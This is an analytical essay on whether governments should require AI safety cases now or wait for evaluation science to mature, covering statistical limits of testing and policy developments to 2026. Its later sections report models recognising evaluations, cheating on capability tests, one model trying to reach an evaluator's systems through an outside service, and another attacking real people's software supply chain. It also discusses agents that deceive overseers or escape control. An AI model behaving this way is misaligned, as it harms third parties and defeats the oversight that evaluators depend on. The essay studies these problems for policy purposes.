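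Apollo Research expected the science of evaluation to mature in three stages. Researchers would first explore different methods. Companies, academics and officials would then informally agree on good practice. Finally, the field would be "ready for law", with accepted tests and a defined consequence for each result. Apollo compared this last stage to aviation after about 1960, when statistical analysis began to support safety standards.

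The comparison with aviation is a weaker argument for delay than it first appears. The American Air Commerce Act, which introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft, dates from 1926, in what Apollo Research treats as aviation's middle stage. Officials were therefore approving aircraft more than 30 years before the field was mature by Apollo's standard. Apollo also told NIST, the American standards agency, that clear guidance and standards could help small businesses compete and make investment less risky, so it was not arguing against regulation.

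### Why testing alone cannot establish a very low risk

Apollo hoped that mature evaluations would provide statistical guarantees, for example, that a bad outcome occurs less than once in 10,000 normal uses.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, the testers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

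(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*pn*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the condition becomes *pn* ≥ 3. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Apollo's example would take 30,000 trials without a failure, which a developer could run if each trial were short and cheap. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a far stricter yearly limit of 10^-7, for which the rule gives 3 / 10^-7, or the 30 million years mentioned earlier.

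Running 30 million copies for one year would not solve the problem. The copies are the same model, so a jailbreak that works on one probably works on all of them, and the trials are not independent. The objective also limits the risk from the whole deployment, not from each copy. If the model answered a billion requests a year, the average request could have at most a 10^-16 chance of causing a catastrophe. Testers who checked a million requests a second would need about 950 years to establish that.

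A safety case is supposed to make a risk testable by dividing it into parts. Suppose one serious attacker a year tries to misuse the model and must get past three safeguards. Two of them fail at most once in 1,000 attempts, and the third at most once in 10. Multiplying these rates gives a risk of at most 10^-7 a year. To support the rates, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure for each of the first two safeguards and about 30 for the third, which is practical.

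But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a single jailbreak defeats all three, the yearly risk could be as high as one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the limit. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal a shared weakness, so the developer has to argue that there is none, and a reviewer has to judge that argument. The dispute about timing was largely about whether anyone could yet judge such arguments well enough for the law to depend on the result.

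### The argument for waiting

Clymer and colleagues advised regulators to issue soft guidelines before hard standards. They thought that hard standards would make the process more rigorous but that AI safety science was too immature to support them. A regulator that set hard standards in 2024 might have committed itself to tests that researchers soon abandoned.

Buhl and colleagues also warned that if nobody dealt with the weaknesses in methods and review, safety cases could give false assurance by reaching unreliable or biased conclusions that people trusted too much, in which case using them might be a mistake.

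For example, suppose 10 of every 100 models are too dangerous to release. Inexperienced reviewers approve half of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones, so they approve 86 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Review lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 6%, but customers and ministers may take approval to mean that the risk is close to zero.

Even this poor review halves the number of dangerous releases, although it also holds back nine safe models. But the public would have been safer without it if approval leads people to drop other precautions and each dangerous model released becomes more than twice as likely to cause harm. The danger of false assurance therefore depends on how people treat an approval, which a regulator can influence by publishing its doubts and keeping other safeguards compulsory.

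Anthropic made the best-known case against early enforcement in a July 2024 letter about California's SB 1047. It argued that companies were still learning how to prevent catastrophes, so state officials could easily misjudge which measures worked and impose useless burdens. Anthropic wanted legislators to remove most of the enforcement that could occur before any harm and focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. Developers would still publish safety plans, and after a catastrophe the quality of a company's plan would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care. Legislators made some of the changes, and in August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

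Deterrence has one clear advantage when forecasts are poor, because after an accident nobody has to predict whether harm will occur. But a court would still have to decide whether the developer's plan had been good enough. Anthropic's proposal would have postponed that difficult judgement until after people had been hurt, by which time the science might have improved. That delay may be reasonable for harms a company can pay for, but it is a poor approach to the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

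Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with broad principles partly addresses this worry. In their view, immature science affects how specific a requirement should be but is not a reason to have no requirement.

### The argument for requiring safety cases at once

If governments wait for better evaluations while companies keep releasing more capable models, the public bears the risk of whatever existing evaluations miss. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. Under that approach, a powerful system stays unreleased if nobody can write a convincing safety case for it, and supporters would say the requirement was working properly.

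Requiring safety cases early would also give companies more reason to fund research on evaluations. A company that is allowed to release its model without good evaluations has limited commercial reason to pay for them, since better tests might only produce unwelcome results. If the company needed a convincing safety case to sell the model, better tests would help it reach the market.

A developer might object that it has good reasons to believe its system is safe but cannot put them all in writing. Buhl and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but find it hard to imagine in practice. They may dismiss it too quickly, because they also say in the same paper that some of what developers know is hard to pass on. Still, a regulator could not safely make an exception for reasons a company cannot explain.

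Cohen, Kolt and colleagues reached a stricter conclusion about long-term planning agents in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). These are AI systems that make plans and choose the one they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. The paper's main example is a reinforcement learning agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible. Because the people who run the agent can withhold its reward, a sufficiently capable agent would have an incentive to make sure they could not, by deceiving them or removing them from the process.

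A test that gives a sufficiently capable agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous, because the agent may succeed. If the opportunity is not real, an agent that notices this can behave well and wait for a better one, so the test proves little. Cohen and colleagues concluded that tests were unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of such agents and that governments should not let developers build them. Under their proposal, regulators would identify the resources that could produce such an agent, strictly control them and require developers to report them.

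The main argument for waiting was that evaluations were poor, and Cohen and colleagues used the same premise to argue for banning certain highly capable agents. Their reasoning would also defeat most safety cases for these agents. An inability argument would fail because the agents are capable by definition, and a trustworthiness argument would depend on behaviour that testers cannot trust. A mathematical proof might avoid both problems, but AISI listed whether such proofs are practical among the open questions.

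Real systems may not fit the description. A model trained with rewards does not necessarily plan to maximise reward, and may learn only habits that earned reward during training. The proposal also requires regulators to decide which agents are too capable. If they cannot rely on tests, they need another measure, and training computation has the same drawbacks here as for licences.

The category has become less hypothetical since 2024, however. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they train them partly by reinforcement learning. If the argument is right, it may apply to the successors of existing products.

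### Immature methods and missing safeguards

Buhl and colleagues took a position between these two. They listed five challenges to using safety cases, and their advice depended on what was missing.

| Challenge | Why it is difficult | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on methods | The use is new, frontier AI is opaque and general-purpose, and experts disagree about how much assurance existing techniques give | Developers should write cases now, but decision-makers should not rely on them until the methods are more robust |
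| Building safeguards for dangerous systems | Users can get round refusals with jailbreaks, and future systems might deliberately subvert safeguards | Decision-makers can use safety cases now; developers should not deploy such systems until the safeguards exist |
| Organising the review | Cases contain secrets, and reviewers may have the wrong incentives | Assign clear roles, store cases securely, and consider appeals or audits of the reviewing body |
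| Finding expert reviewers | Governments may have to pay unusually high salaries and obtain access to models | Start with bodies that only advise, and give them power to decide later |
| Involving outsiders | Few suitable organisations exist | Fund them, but do not wait for them |

The position depends mainly on the difference between the first two rows. When evaluation methods are immature, a safety case is a poor source of information. Suppose the imaginary model scores well below the apprentice, but the reviewers are not sure that the exercises resemble real attacks. They should give the case less weight and look for other evidence, such as the record of similar models already in use. The model might still be safe, since the uncertainty comes from the methods used to judge it.

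Now suppose the model easily beats the apprentice, and its only safeguard is training to refuse harmful requests, which a red team gets past in an hour. The reviewers can easily tell that the model is dangerous and that the developer lacks a safeguard that would contain it. More confidence in the method would not make the model safer, so the developer should not deploy it.

A regulator could let weak systems through on an imperfect safety case while refusing powerful ones that lack proven safeguards. Buhl and colleagues accept that regulators may delay using safety cases until those regulators can explain to developers what they expect. But Buhl and colleagues also expect standards to need repeated revision, and think the methods can improve only if developers write real cases. A government that waited for finished methods before anyone wrote a case might therefore wait indefinitely.

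The weakness of this compromise is that a reviewer may be unable to tell a safeguard that works but can't yet be proven to work by any accepted method from one that fails in a way nobody has found. The safety case is unconvincing either way. The reviewer can instead rely on how capable the system is, treating doubt about a weak system leniently and doubt about a powerful one strictly. But this requires a capability evaluation that can at least distinguish a weak system from a powerful one.

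In 2024, Buhl and colleagues reasonably thought that the available techniques, despite their flaws, were plausibly adequate for the systems of the time. Their position becomes harder to apply if evaluations get less reliable as models get more capable.

### New evidence about the reliability of evaluations

Events since 2024 suggest that this has happened. On 2 December 2026, AISI's staff published two accounts of their tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers still cannot guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Marie Buhl, the first author of the 2024 paper, is one of the researchers.

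In 96% of runs of one test before release, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This weakens any argument that treats good behaviour in tests as a sample of behaviour in ordinary use, though it does not establish that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could weaken the evidence. After 3,000 runs without bad behaviour, a developer could normally claim that the rate was below 0.1%. If only the 4% of runs without any sign of suspicion resemble ordinary use, 120 runs are left, and the limit rises to 2.5%. The limit may need to be higher still, since a model might suspect a test without writing it down. But if suspicion has no effect on behaviour, all 3,000 runs still count.

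Developers have not yet shown which of these is closer to the truth. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers of a safety case need that information to know how far to adjust the results.

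Anthropic has at least acknowledged the problem in its safety arguments. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it lists among the limitations that its models may be aware of evaluations more often, and be better at acting covertly, than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A regulator could not approve a model just because its developer had been frank about these points, but would know which parts of the argument to challenge.

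Bad behaviour in tests is easier to interpret than good behaviour. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

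Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Tests can therefore still give a regulator good grounds to reject a safety case, although a clean result has become a weaker reason to accept one. This supports requiring safety cases on the terms Buhl and colleagues suggested, under which a failed case could stop a release but a successful one would not be enough to justify it.

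Capability scores can also be unreliable because models sometimes cheat in evaluations. AISI found cheating in its own evaluations and regards the cases it detected as a minimum. In one cyber test that staff had accidentally made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. When a model cheats successfully, its score may be a poor measure of the skill being tested. The developer may have to repeat the test if it notices the cheating, and if it doesn't notice, the safety case will rely on an inaccurate score.

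This evidence confirms that evaluations are still an unsteady basis for law, as the argument for waiting claimed. But it undermines the hope that waiting would solve the problem. AISI found that oversight was getting harder as models improved, so a government that waits for the science to catch up may fall further behind. The findings most strongly support Cohen and colleagues, who predicted that capable agents would defeat tests by recognising them, although a model that recognises a test is not necessarily planning to escape human control.

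Reviewers are also short of resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from the pace of development and the rising cost of computing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that their assessment for METR was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. METR expects better terms in future. An immediate legal requirement could guarantee such reviewers access, but it would also increase the number of cases they have to read.

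### The debate over policy since 2025

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell challenged the case for delay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that policy should rest on evidence but argued that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. The available evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure, and companies control much of the rest. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had also tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

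Casper and colleagues proposed regulating first in ways that produce evidence. Their 15 objectives included model registration, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. A safety case would also produce evidence, because it makes a company reveal why it thinks its model is safe and gives researchers real arguments to criticise. The proposal therefore strengthens the argument for requiring developers to write and share safety cases early. It gives less support to an early veto, since a regulator can collect evidence without blocking anything.

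AISI has stayed closer to the advice of Clymer and colleagues to start with guidelines. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, says that rapid progress has outpaced several of companies' risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. AISI nevertheless does not want to impose requirements itself. It plans to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. This supports those who want to settle the methods first, although an institute without regulatory powers would naturally choose this approach, and ministers could still legislate while the work continues.

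OpenAI's change of position is the clearest gain for those who favor acting early. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities. Lehane wrote that no first step would be perfect but that waiting too long was now the greater risk. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

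Six days later, OpenAI backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent assessment. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported such a federal requirement.

This weakens Anthropic's 2024 argument that the state should mostly hold back until companies had learned what works, because a leading developer now says that the law should not wait. Lehane's article is weaker evidence for safety cases in particular, because it does not mention them. It does say that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place. A developer could hardly demonstrate this without writing much of a safety case, but a law might also accept a report of test results.

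Accounts of the proposal differ on whether OpenAI wants the law to block a release. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's requests. In the article itself, Lehane mentions such an evaluation only as something OpenAI required of its own Astra model before wider use inside the company. Stanciuc also observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's preferred rules would build on its blueprint from earlier in the year, which starts from the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

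Lehane says developers should meet certain safety standards even if doing so slows the growth of capabilities. That agrees with the people who argued in 2024 that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but it is hard to reconcile with the blueprint, which would let a release go ahead if the government's evaluators missed their deadline.
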